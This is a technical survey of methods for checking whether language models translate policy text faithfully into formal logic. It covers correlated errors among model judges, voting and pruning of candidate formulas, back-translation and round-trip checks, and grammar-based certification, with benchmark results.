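Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study two models that each judge whether a claim is true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both be wrong 0.5% of the time. If every mistake of the better model were also a mistake of the other, the rate would be 5%. The team measured a correlation of about 0.25 between models' written answers, which gives 2.1%, four times the rate for independent errors.

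Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the correlation into a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to the work of a policy checker. The average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

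k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Three models with the same correlation φ would be equivalent to about 1.7. The total stays below 1/φ, or about 2.6, no matter how many models are added.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time. Shared errors are probably less common on clearly written policies, because a third of the items came from those on which human readers disagreed most, and a verdict counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

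Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared mistake. The models may also have given different wrong answers, which a comparison would have exposed.

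Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using simple classifiers that read truth judgments from a model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between pairs mattered at least as much as the correlation. A more accurate third translator may therefore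 help more than one that differs more from the first two.

Sampling one model repeatedly is weaker still. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, in 62% of cases, but was also wrong less often when it did, in 36% of them.

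Disagreement between translations is more informative than agreement. If two translations of a sentence aren't equivalent, at most one can be faithful to a given reading, so either at least one is wrong or the sentence is ambiguous. A checker can act on that without knowing how the errors are correlated. Agreement is stronger evidence when the translators have fewer causes of error in common, so it helps to use different models, prompts and worked examples. The translators must still share a vocabulary and its descriptions for the solver to compare their formulas, so these remain a common cause of error.

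### Voting on verdicts or on formulas

LINC translates the text ten times and takes a majority vote on the prover's verdicts instead of comparing the formulas. The translations therefore don't need to use the same symbols, as long as each one is consistent with itself. But a verdict carries much less information than a formula. It can only be true, false or uncertain, so two unrelated mistakes can easily lead to the same verdict.

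The mistakes also tend to favor the same answer, because a missing premise or a mismatched predicate usually blocks a proof, and every blocked proof counts as a vote for "uncertain". Seven translations, each with a different gap, can outvote three correct ones. This bias makes a policy checker err on the safe side. When An and colleagues ran LINC on their benchmark, only 1 of its 76 approvals was wrong, but it approved just 6.6% of the valid claims.

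Comparing the formulas themselves keeps unrelated mistakes distinct. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, used this comparison to choose among translations of mathematical problems into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. One problem was to multiply 6 by the repeating decimal 0.666..., which GPT-4 wrote, in four attempts, as 0.66, as 0.6666, and twice as 2/3. The two correct translations used different variable names but were equivalent, while neither wrong translation was equivalent to any other.

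The method generates ten candidates and uses automated provers to test which are equivalent, comparing premises with premises and conclusions with conclusions. It then picks a formula from the largest group of equivalent candidates. The baseline asks GPT-4 to rank its own candidates.

| GPT-4's chosen translation was correct | Baseline | Largest equivalent group |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (400 problems) | 37.5% | 42.0% |
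| miniF2F (488 problems) | 32.9% | 41.1% |

The gain depended on how hard the problems were. At level 4 of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 34.0%. At the hardest level it stayed at 24.3%, probably because the correct translation was too rare among the ten candidates to form the largest group. Stronger provers found slightly more equivalences, 2.33 instead of 2.13 per problem, but this hardly changed the results.

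Grouping translations by provable equivalence can also put formulas with different meanings together. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem are equivalent because both are provable. In the same way, the correct translation of the decimal problem may be grouped with the trivial statement 4 = 4. A policy checker has a milder version of this problem. Its solver can do arithmetic, so it may treat a translation that leaves the arithmetic to the solver as equivalent to one where the translator already did it.

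### Discarding translations before the vote

Some translations are clearly wrong even without comparing them with the others. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact on AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. Each puzzle has several answer options, exactly one of them correct. A language model first writes a plain-language plan that lists the objects, the variables and the constraint for each sentence. It then writes a Z3 program from the plan and gets up to two attempts to repair faulty code. The system samples the plans at random but not the code, to get variety without extra syntax errors.

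The solver then tests every answer option against the program. If no option fits or several do, the system discards the program. SatLM gives no answer in similar cases, but this system takes a vote among the remaining programs.

When GPT-4 wrote 20 programs per puzzle, a vote among all of them got 45.1% of the puzzles right, and discarding some programs before the vote raised this to 78.4%. The GPT-4o results show how much each extra translation adds. The vote-only column gives the results of imitating LINC's method.

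| Programs per puzzle | Vote only | Vote after discarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 44.1% | 64.0% |
| 10 | 44.7% | 72.2% |
| 20 | 44.6% | 78.0% |

Voting alone stopped helping after about five programs. Discarding programs helped because it used the fact that every puzzle has one right answer, which can't be learned by comparing the programs' answers.

Using more programs also let the system answer more puzzles, but it hardly improved the accuracy of those answers, which is what matters for a checker that reports only answers it trusts. With one GPT-4 program per puzzle, the system had a usable program for 43.3% of puzzles and answered 84.1% of those correctly. With 20 programs per puzzle, a consistency test and a vote, it could answer 91.7% of puzzles and got 85.5% of those right.

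Newer models do much better at these puzzles. With 20 programs, GPT-5.2 got 93.9% right and Gemini 3 Flash 95.7%. Ni and colleagues also found eight wrong labels and one mismatched question among the 230 test items, so a perfect system could score only about 96%. When scores are this close to the limit, the formulas add little to accuracy. For example, Kimi K2.5 scored 95.4% with ten programs and 95.7% by reasoning in words.

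A policy checker can use only part of this method. It can discard a translation whose premises contradict each other, provided the customer's facts are consistent. But it can't require a definite answer from every translation, because a real policy may leave a question open. If the handbook doesn't cover part-time staff, a correct translation of a question about them will lead to "satisfiable", and discarding it would favour translations with invented premises.

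### Measuring the disagreement

A system can use disagreement between translations as a measure of risk and withhold the riskiest answers, instead of accepting or rejecting by vote. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, sampled several SMT-LIB programs for each question and tested which measures of disagreement best predicted a wrong answer. One measure was how often the solver gave the same answer across the programs.

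Another measure, grammar entropy, does not use the solver. SMT-LIB has a grammar, a set of rules for building scripts out of smaller parts. A parser records which rules each sampled program uses, for example whether a formula begins with `and` or with `=>`. Grammar entropy is higher when the model builds its programs in more varied ways. The team also trained a small classifier to combine 25 such measures.

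Each measure's score is the chance that it assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. A measure no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge.

| Model and dataset | Agreement of solver answers | Grammar entropy | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, StrategyQA | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
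| DeepSeek-V3, StrategyQA | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| o3-mini, ProofWriter | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, ProofWriter | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Agreement among the solver's answers was a moderate signal throughout. Grammar entropy ranged from excellent to nearly useless on the same dataset, depending on the model. The excellent score of 0.93 is probably based on very few mistakes. The formulas from o3-mini gave the right answer to 94% of ProofWriter questions overall, and the error rates published for this test are all below 1%.

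Withholding the most uncertain answers removed between 14% and 100% of the errors, depending on the model and dataset. The trained combination did better than agreement alone in every row, but to train it, a company would need examples from its own policy already marked right or wrong. Grammar entropy also depends on the form of the formulas rather than their meaning, so two equivalent formulas with different structures raise it, and a mistake that the model repeats word for word lowers it.

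Ganguly and colleagues also tested the probabilities that DeepSeek-V3 assigned to its own words, a common measure of a model's confidence. These scored between 0.52 and 0.70, so on most datasets they were weak predictors of whether the formula was right.

### Training a translator on agreed formulas

Agreement can also replace human labels when someone trains a smaller, faster translator. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), Hou, Erata and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 translate each training text ten times. Z3 sorted the ten formulas into groups of equivalent ones. The team then calculated the entropy of the groups,

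−Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the share of translations in group i. If all ten formulas are equivalent, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, a split of nine to one gives 0.33, an even split into two groups gives 0.69, and ten different formulas give 2.30.

The entropy determines which formula becomes the training label:

- Low entropy: a formula from the largest group
- Medium entropy: the choice of a language model, which judges the two largest groups
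- High entropy: a merger of the two leading formulas, or no label at all

The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the chosen labels, and tested it on FOLIO with a fixed vocabulary.

| Translator | First attempt right | At least one of ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 15.6% | 21.9% |
| Trained on the large model's formulas without selection | 39.9% | 50.3% |
| Trained on formulas selected by agreement | 44.1% | 55.2% |
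| Qwen3-14B, a larger untrained model | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the large model's translations, and selecting those translations by agreement added about four points. The trained model typically responded in 4 seconds, compared with 17 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. That would make it practical to translate a claim several times, although repeated translations by one small model would share even more mistakes than translations by three different large models.

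A separate analysis in the same paper tested how well group size picks out the right formula. The trained model scored much lower there, and the paper doesn't explain why, so only the differences within this analysis are meaningful. A randomly chosen formula was right for 24.1% of the texts and one from the largest group for 25.9%, so voting gained only 1.8 percentage points. One of the two largest groups contained the right formula for 30.6% of the texts, and at least one of the ten formulas was right for 31.5%. When the ten included a right formula, it was nearly always in one of the two largest groups, which suggests showing both groups to a judge or a person instead of trusting the larger one.

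The prompt for FOLIO also contains an example of a shared cause of error. In one premise of its worked example, exactly one of two things holds for Rina: she is a student, or she doesn't know that caffeine is a drug. In SMT-LIB, `xor` means that exactly one of two statements is true, so the translation is simple:

```
Right:   (xor (Student rina)
              (not (AwareThatDrug rina caffeine)))
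Prompt:  (not (xor (Student rina)
                   (not (AwareThatDrug rina caffeine))))
```

The version in the prompt means the opposite, that both statements are true or neither is. The example repeats the mistake in its next premise. All ten translations start from this prompt. If the model copied the mistake each time, Z3 would put all ten formulas in one group with an entropy of 0, and the wrong formula would become a training label without a judge checking it.

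## Translating the formula back into ordinary language

The people who know the rules best, such as an airline's refunds manager, probably can't read SMT-LIB, so they can't check a translation by comparing formulas. A back-translation turns the formula back into English so they can compare it with the original sentence.

Researchers use the returned text in two ways. A person or a language model can compare it with the original and look for differences in meaning. Or a language model can translate the returned text into a new formula, and a solver can test whether the two formulas are equivalent. In this second method, called the round trip, a solver makes the final comparison instead of a person or a language model.

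### The round trip, step by step

Amrollahi and colleagues combined the round trip with automatic repair and ran it on their Texas rules. The earlier example, "Drivers need not signal on an empty road", shows how it works:

1. **Translation.** A language model writes the original formula, EmptyRoad → ¬MustSignal.
2. **Back-translation.** In a separate call, the model gets only the formula and the vocabulary and describes the formula in English. Suppose it writes "Drivers must signal unless the road is empty."
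3. **Retranslation.** In another separate call, the model translates that sentence and gets ¬EmptyRoad → MustSignal.
4. **Solver check.** Z3 tests whether the two formulas are equivalent, and they aren't.
5. **Diagnosis.** A language model receives both texts and both formulas. It checks the three translation steps in order and stops at the first one that changed the meaning, which here is back-translation. Its explanation may refer only to the input and output of that step.
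6. **Repair.** The model redoes the faulty step with the explanation in its prompt. The program then reruns any later steps and repeats the solver check. It gives up after three rounds.

The team ran this on both the traffic rules and the wildlife rules, once using Claude Opus 4.6 for every step and once using GPT-5.2. They also tried two simpler kinds of repair, redoing a randomly chosen step and starting again from the original rule. The table shows the share of rules for which the two formulas ended up equivalent.

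| Rules and model | No repair | Random step redone | Started again | Diagnosed step redone | Same, with Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | the same run |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% | the same run |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

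Diagnosis clearly helped Claude on the traffic rules. On the wildlife rules, diagnosis had a small lead over starting again, but the lead disappeared when the team repeated the experiment twice. GPT did slightly worse with its own diagnoses than by starting again.

### Where GPT went wrong

GPT-5.2 located the fault in the original translation in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses. Claude spread its diagnoses over all three steps and chose retranslation most often. When the original formula changes, the program must also redo both later steps, so GPT's repairs amounted to starting again with an extra call for the diagnosis. On the wildlife rules, GPT needed about 26 calls per successful repair, compared with 12 for starting again without a diagnosis.

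The prompt caused most of the problem because it had the model check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When Amrollahi and colleagues asked GPT to consider all three steps together, the share of diagnoses that named the original translation fell from 84% to 9% on the traffic rules and from 96% to 16% on the wildlife rules, and GPT chose retranslation most of the time. A diagnosis that depends so much on the order of the instructions isn't very useful. Having Claude diagnose GPT's output worked better and reduced the number of calls per repair to between six and eight.

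Claude's diagnoses were not always right either. One of the researchers read 11 of Claude's failed round trips without seeing its diagnoses, and identified the same faulty step as Claude in 7.

A wrong diagnosis can hide an error in the original formula. If the model attributes the failure to back-translation or retranslation, the repair doesn't change the original formula, which is the one a policy checker would use. About three-quarters of Claude's traffic diagnoses named one of these two steps, so much of the rise from 44.7% to 85.3% came from clearing alarms rather than correcting formulas. That is right if the alarms were false, but if the original formula was also wrong, the rule now passes with its error.

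### How a dropped condition survives

Suppose a handbook has the rule "Full-time staff with more than 12 months' service may take parental leave if they give 30 days' notice." The model forgets the notice:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) mayTakeLeave)
```

The back-translator describes this formula accurately: "Full-time staff with more than 12 months' service may take parental leave." The model accurately translates that sentence back into the same formula, so Z3 finds the two formulas equivalent and the rule passes. A checker that uses this formula will approve immediate leave for someone who has given no notice.

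If back-translation and retranslation are both accurate, the round trip reproduces the original formula even if that formula is wrong, because the retranslating model is given only the back-translated text. Amrollahi and colleagues call such a result a fixed point, and give a dropped condition as an example of an error that their check can't detect.

They therefore describe agreement as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation. Agreement isn't strictly necessary, though, because the original formula can be right despite a disagreement, as it was in the signalling example. As with redundant translation, a disagreement points to a mistake somewhere or to an ambiguity.

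Agreement could still be useful evidence if rules that are hard to translate are also hard to translate back, because disagreements would then be concentrated among the rules most likely to be mistranslated. The expert who compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules found a fault in 1 of the 14 that had passed the round trip and in 3 of the 11 that had failed. This fits the idea, but with so few formulas the difference could be chance, and most of the formulas that failed were faithful.

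The team also ran a larger automatic comparison of each original rule with its returned text, using a small language-inference model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. They counted the meaning as having drifted if this model classed the two texts as unrelated or contradictory. Rules that still failed the solver check after diagnosis and repair drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, depending on the model and the legal code. In the four sets of results combined, 23 of 75 failing rules and 57 of 378 passing rules had drifted. Across all the repair methods, about 16% of passing rules had drifted.

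This 16% is a poor estimate of how many passing formulas are wrong. The inference model was not trained on legal text, and its mistakes raise the figure. But the figure also leaves out errors like the one in the parental-leave example, where dropping a condition makes the rule stronger. The team did not count "strengthened" texts as drift, because back-translations that repeat the vocabulary's long predicate names often look stricter than the original even when the formula is faithful. Over a fifth of the passing rules were classed as strengthened, and nobody knows how many of them had really lost a condition.

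### Comparing the two English texts

A reader who compares the returned text with the handbook will see that the notice period is missing. This comparison uses the original sentence, so it can catch errors that the round trip can't. But it works only if the back-translation describes the formula accurately. A language model that has just read the handbook's rule may include the notice period in its description even though the formula omits it.

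*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that removes that temptation. One model describes the formal text without seeing the requirement, and a second model, the judge, compares the description with the requirement without seeing the formal text. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of a list, but the contract (the formal statement of what the program must guarantee) has `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which keeps everything except the last element. The first model reports that the result contains all the elements except the last one, and the judge spots the contradiction.

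To test the tool, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text, each labelled faithful or not. The formal texts are contracts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and mathematical statements in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Nearly a third of the pairs contain a rewrite that leaves the meaning unchanged, such as a double negation. Without these rewrites, a judge could score well just by detecting edits.

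The table shows the average of the share of faithful pairs that the judge accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs that it rejected. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the judging.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that sees the requirement and the formal text | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
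| claimcheck, with the judge also seeing the formal text | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Hiding the requirement from the back-translator seems to help. When Amster and colleagues showed it the requirement, the share of unfaithful pairs that the judge caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

However, most of claimcheck's advantage comes from accepting more faithful pairs, not from catching more unfaithful ones. On Lean, it accepted about 87% of the faithful statements, compared with about 71% for the single call with the list. But it also accepted 11.6% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 4.1% for the single call. Anyone mainly worried about false approvals would prefer the single call on Lean.

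The advantage also shrinks as judges improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91% and 95% in a single call without the list. With the list, its score was within a point of its claimcheck score on all four languages. However, this test used the weaker version of claimcheck, in which the judge is also given the formal text. With less capable judges, claimcheck scored up to 27 points higher than a plain single call.

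The errors in this test are also mostly artificial. In the Isabelle and Rocq parts, 92% and 83% of the unfaithful statements are simply the negation of the right one, which is the easiest kind of error to notice. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on Lean statements with real model errors, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Direct judgement beat back-translation in that comparison, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.85 against 0.65. The case for replacing a direct judge with back-translation is therefore fairly good for weaker models and doubtful for strong ones. Running both takes little compute, and they fail in different ways.

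### Back-translating an agent's rules

The same idea works for rules that govern what an AI agent may do. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a program that checks each action of an agent, such as cancelling a booking, against rules written in Datalog, a simple logical language of "if" rules. A language model can write these rules from a company's policy. It splits the policy into numbered requirements, and every rule must cite one. The back-translator is then given only a rule and the number of its requirement, describes the rule in English, and compares this description with the requirement.

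Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline's customer-service policy five times and tried each version on three new tasks, with five attempts per task. A policy they wrote by hand succeeded in all 15 attempts. Two of the automatic versions also succeeded in all 15, and the other three succeeded in 14, 13 and 10.

Seven of the eight failures were cancellations that the agent should have been able to make. The main cause was a misplaced condition. Under the airline's policy, the customer's reason for cancelling matters only if the right to cancel comes from travel insurance. The translated rules demanded an accepted reason for every cancellation. Simplified, the difference is:

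- Right: ((Insured ∧ AcceptedReason) ∨ OtherGround) → MayCancel
- Wrong: ((Insured ∨ OtherGround) ∧ AcceptedReason) → MayCancel

An accurate back-translation of the wrong rule would state that every cancellation needs an accepted reason. A careful comparison should have caught the error, but the rule still got through. Palumbo and colleagues also compared the rules with a language model's verdicts on recorded conversations, but every cancellation in those recordings broke the policy, so a rule that was too strict gave the same answers as the right one. They did not test the pipeline without back-translation, so we don't know how much it helped.

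### Scoring clause by clause

A judge that gives one verdict on a long sentence can easily miss a small difference, so Monty, Liu and colleagues' tool for translating descriptions of Java code, compares the texts piece by piece. A language model first describes the formula in English, with instructions to keep every bound and condition even if the sentence becomes clumsy. The judge then checks that the description includes every clause of the original and adds nothing, and scores the match from −1 (a complete contradiction) to 1 (a perfect match). Monty averages eight such scores and discards any formula with an average below 0.6.

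In the list-insertion example, one candidate formula requires the position to be less than the size of the list, which wrongly rules out inserting at the end. The formula's description in ordinary language made this mistake visible, and the formula scored 0.525 and was dropped.

The table compares the whole tool, including its tests of the code and its questions to the programmer, with using a model's first formula. A formula counts as correct if it is equivalent to a reference formula.

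| Descriptions and model | First formula right | Right when Monty gives an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main set (416), GPT-oss | 85.3% | 92.8% |
| Main set (416), Qwen2.5-Coder | 75.0% | 91.6% |
| Written by a person (39), GPT-oss | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| Written by a person (39), Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.1% | 85.2% |
| Deliberately false (66), GPT-oss | 54.5% | 61.3% |
| Deliberately false (66), Qwen2.5-Coder | 16.7% | 22.7% |

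The remaining 20 of the 541 descriptions go with buggy code. On these, precision rose from 60% to 70% for GPT-oss and to 75% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

Monty helps the smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder, a lot, partly because it returns no answer when no formula scores well enough. On the main set, Qwen2.5-Coder produced 315 correct formulas with Monty, hardly more than the 312 from its first attempt, but far fewer wrong ones. Stronger models gained less. On 96 of the descriptions, Monty raised precision from 88.5% to 95.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 90.6% to 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

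Most of this improvement probably doesn't come from the clause scores. When Liu and colleagues tested the scores alone, a randomly chosen right formula outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 66% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Judging the formula directly, without back-translation, gave 62%, and a plain comparison of the two English texts gave 61%, so all three methods were weak. The main set contains only true descriptions of working code, so running the code is a very effective filter there. A policy checker has no code to run and would have to rely on the scores.

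The scoring prompt may be part of the problem. It lists end points ("including 65 or not") among the things to compare, but it also includes instructions for the judge to ignore fine details and allow reasonable additions such as explicit ranges. That tolerance suits programmers' loose descriptions, though in a refund policy an added range can change who gets a refund.

### What judges miss

The back-translation is in English, so it can be ambiguous in the same way as the original. Suppose "Some guard watches every door" means that a single guard watches all the doors, but the model writes a formula that allows a different guard at each door. A natural back-translation of that formula is also "Some guard watches every door." The two texts match word for word, so a judge comparing them would miss the error.

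Names cause a similar problem. Suppose the handbook's vocabulary contains a variable `gaveProperNotice`, and no rule connects it to 30 days' notice. The back-translator will write "if they gave proper notice", and a judge will probably accept that. But the solver treats `gaveProperNotice` only as a value that may be true or false, so a translated claim can set it to true for someone who gave two days' notice.

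Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe an error in their translation of a mathematical handbook into Lean that no judge in their comparison caught. One entry concerns the zeros of a certain function (the points where it equals 0), listed in order of their distance from the origin. The Lean version instead listed all the zeros in one quarter of the plane in order of their horizontal coordinate. No such list exists, because some zeros have horizontal coordinates as close to 0 as you like, so none can come first. The theorem's assumptions can therefore never hold, which makes the theorem vacuous. The back-translation check passed the translation, as did GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 when they judged it directly.

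A mechanical test exposed the error. A program replaced the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement, and the proof still worked, which normally means that the assumptions contradict each other. In a policy checker, the solver run that looks for the finding "impossible" also tests for contradictory assumptions.

Mei and Douglas combined this test with a direct judge, a back-translation judge, and a program that checks equations by substituting numbers. They then measured how many of the statements each method accepted were wrong.

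| Test set | GPT-5.5 judging directly | Claude Opus 4.6 judging directly | All checks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook of functions | 15.7% | 31.0% | 4.8% |
| Graduate mathematics | 4.4% | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | 14.8% | 21.4% | 9.2% |

The combination was the safest on all three sets, but it also wrongly flagged 45%, 38% and 15% of the correct statements, compared with 18%, 11% and 8% for GPT-5.5 alone. Someone has to review each flagged statement. Judging statements in batches of 16 to save money made both models accept more errors on every set, so it is better to judge translations one at a time.

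Judges also make mistakes on ordinary logic. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) checked 50 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.5 by hand, drawn mostly from cases where something had already gone wrong. The judge flagged formulas that were merely equivalent rewordings, even though its prompt listed the standard equivalences. It also missed six real errors, including formulas in which one predicate had replaced another.

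The verdicts are much less reliable on difficult material. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a language-model judge caught 87% of unfaithful Lean statements overall, but of the 78 graduate-level statements it flagged, only 40 were unfaithful. Lean could refute 47 of the statements in the test or show that their assumptions were contradictory. The judge's verdict conflicted with Lean's result on seven of these, and the dataset's label matched Lean's result on five of the seven. Adding Lean's evidence to the judge's prompt did not improve accuracy. Replacing the judge's verdict with Lean's result wherever they conflicted improved it only slightly, because this changed just seven verdicts.

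## Grammars, test cases and human review

A language model that judges a translation may misread the original sentence in the same way as the model that translated it. Some checks rely instead on a hand-written grammar, concrete cases or people who know the rules.

### Deriving the readings from a grammar

*FOL-Proof* (November 2026) presents a program of the same name, by Clark and Katz, that works out a sentence's possible meanings without a language model. It then tests whether a candidate formula matches one of them:

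1. A parser analyses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that people wrote by hand. An ambiguous sentence gets several analyses, for example one for each way of attaching "with a telescope".
2. Each analysis leaves open which quantifier comes first, so a second tool lists every order that the grammar allows.
3. An adapter, which is an ordinary program with fixed rules, turns each result into a first-order formula.
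4. The program matches the candidate's predicate names to those in the derived formulas. It treats Saw, saw and see as the same name but does not match synonyms.
5. Z3 tests whether the candidate is equivalent to any of the derived formulas.

For "Every student saw a teacher", the grammar yields two readings:

- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Teacher(y) ∧ Saw(x, y)))
- ∃y (Teacher(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Saw(x, y)))

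A candidate equivalent to either formula passes. A candidate that begins "there is a student" matches neither and fails. The program returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When the program returns it |
|---|---|
| Certified | The candidate is equivalent to at least one derived reading |
| Not derivable | The search was complete, and the candidate differs from every reading the adapter could translate |
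| Abstain | The search was incomplete, the adapter could not handle the sentence, or Z3 gave no answer |
| Invalid candidate | The formula is malformed, for example because a variable has no quantifier |

A "not derivable" result doesn't prove that the candidate is wrong, since it might match one of the readings the program skips when the adapter can't translate them.

Clark and Katz first gave the program formulas that were known to be correct. It certified all of them on RuleTaker and PrOntoQA, two sets of synthetic reasoning puzzles. On ProofWriter it certified 6,262 of 8,049 (77.8%) and abstained on the rest.

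They also built a harder test, LongFaithCheck, with 2,000 sentences of seven to ten predicates each. Half come with a correct formula and half with a formula that has one deliberate error. The table compares the program with language-model judges and with two methods based on back-translation.

| Method | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
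| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority of three judges | 99.9% | 26.8% |
| Round trip, majority of three models | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| Clause-by-clause scores, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1% | 68.4% |

The comparison favors the grammar because the judges were small open models from 2024 and the sentences came from a generator with its own controlled grammar, which suits a parser.

### What a certificate assumes

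A certificate is only as good as the assumption that readers would accept every reading the grammar derives. The assumption failed in a few cases when Clark and Katz tested real model translations. The program's verdicts agreed with the reference formulas on 99.7% of 3,000 LongFaithCheck translations and 99.7% of 12,682 PrOntoQA translations. All the disagreements were certificates for formulas that differ from the reference, and they follow three patterns:

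| Sentence pattern | Meaning of the certified formula | Meaning of the reference | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some guard watches every door | Each door has a guard, perhaps a different one | One guard watches all the doors | 5 |
| Some ticket is not refundable | No ticket is refundable | At least one ticket is not refundable | 5 |
| Sale tickets are not refundable | At least one sale ticket is not refundable | No sale ticket is refundable | 42 |

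The sentences here illustrate the patterns. Clark and Katz regard the five guard cases as real ambiguity but accept that the other 47 certified readings are not what speakers normally mean. The ticket pattern in the second row is the dangerous one, because a checker using that formula would approve a chatbot's claim that a refundable ticket can't be refunded.

Even when every derived reading is acceptable, a certificate shows only that the formula matches one of them, not that the rule's author meant that reading.

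The adapter also contains choices that the grammar does not determine. RuleTaker's formulas treat "the cat" as the name of one animal, while PrOntoQA's treat Cat as a property. Clark and Katz therefore wrote a separate profile for each kind of text, with a language model's help, and tested the profiles on cases from the benchmarks. The high scores apply to sentence styles they had prepared the program to handle.

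Most company policies would be outside the adapter's range. It does not cover words such as "may" and "must", most statements about time, unrestricted relative clauses, or pronouns that refer to another sentence. Its formulas have no functions or arithmetic. It cannot handle the library's rule, "Anyone who has been a member for at least 30 days may borrow films", for several of these reasons.

Abstentions add up when a conclusion depends on many sentences. Clark and Katz's system answered a puzzle only if the program had certified the question and every premise. All its answers were right, but it answered 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions, 56.7% of PrOntoQA and 70.2% of RuleTaker. When it used the first translation that ran, without a check, it answered 89.8% of the ProofWriter questions and got 85.2% of those right.

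The program's feedback can also help a model repair a rejected formula. Of 500 rejected translations, a model repaired 4.8% within three attempts when told only that the formula had failed, 22.8% when given a short diagnosis, and 62.6% when the prompt included the grammar's own formulas. In the last case the model only needed to copy an answer, so a system could just as well use the grammar's formula directly.

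### Testing a formula on worked instances

A formula can also be tested on particular situations. Raza and Milic-Frayling do this in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025), with a method they call semantic self-verification. A language model translates a puzzle into constraints. For each constraint, it then describes one situation that the original sentence allows and one that it forbids, and translates both. The constraint passes if Z3 finds the allowed situation consistent with it and the forbidden one inconsistent.

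One law-school puzzle is about technicians who repair radios, televisions and video recorders. Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs.

- Wrong: ∃m ¬(Repairs(stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(yolanda, m))
- Right: ∀m ¬(Repairs(stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(yolanda, m))

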